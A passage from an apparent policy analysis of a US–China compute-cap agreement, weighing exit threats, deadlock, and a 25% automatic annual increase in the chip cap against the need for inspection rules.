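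Finke's proposal belongs in the last row if the governments can't agree to extend it. A government that regretted signing could let the agreement expire just by rejecting every proposed condition. The other side would know this and might accept weak conditions to keep the agreement in force.

A fixed cap protects the more cautious government only while the other stays in the agreement. The United States could leave more easily than China, because it has most of the chips and better access to factories. If the United States wanted the cap to grow, its threat to leave would be credible, and China might have to concede. If China wanted the cap to grow and the United States refused, China would gain less by leaving, at least until it could make advanced chips in much larger numbers itself.

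A small automatic increase in the cap makes a deadlock less dangerous for both governments. At 25% a year, rents rise more slowly than under a fixed cap, but still enough to bring the side that wants growth back to negotiations. The cautious side would have to accept 22.5 million more chips by the third year without a safety finding. Whether it could accept that depends on how well inspectors can see what those chips are doing, so the two governments would have to settle the inspection rules before agreeing on a default.
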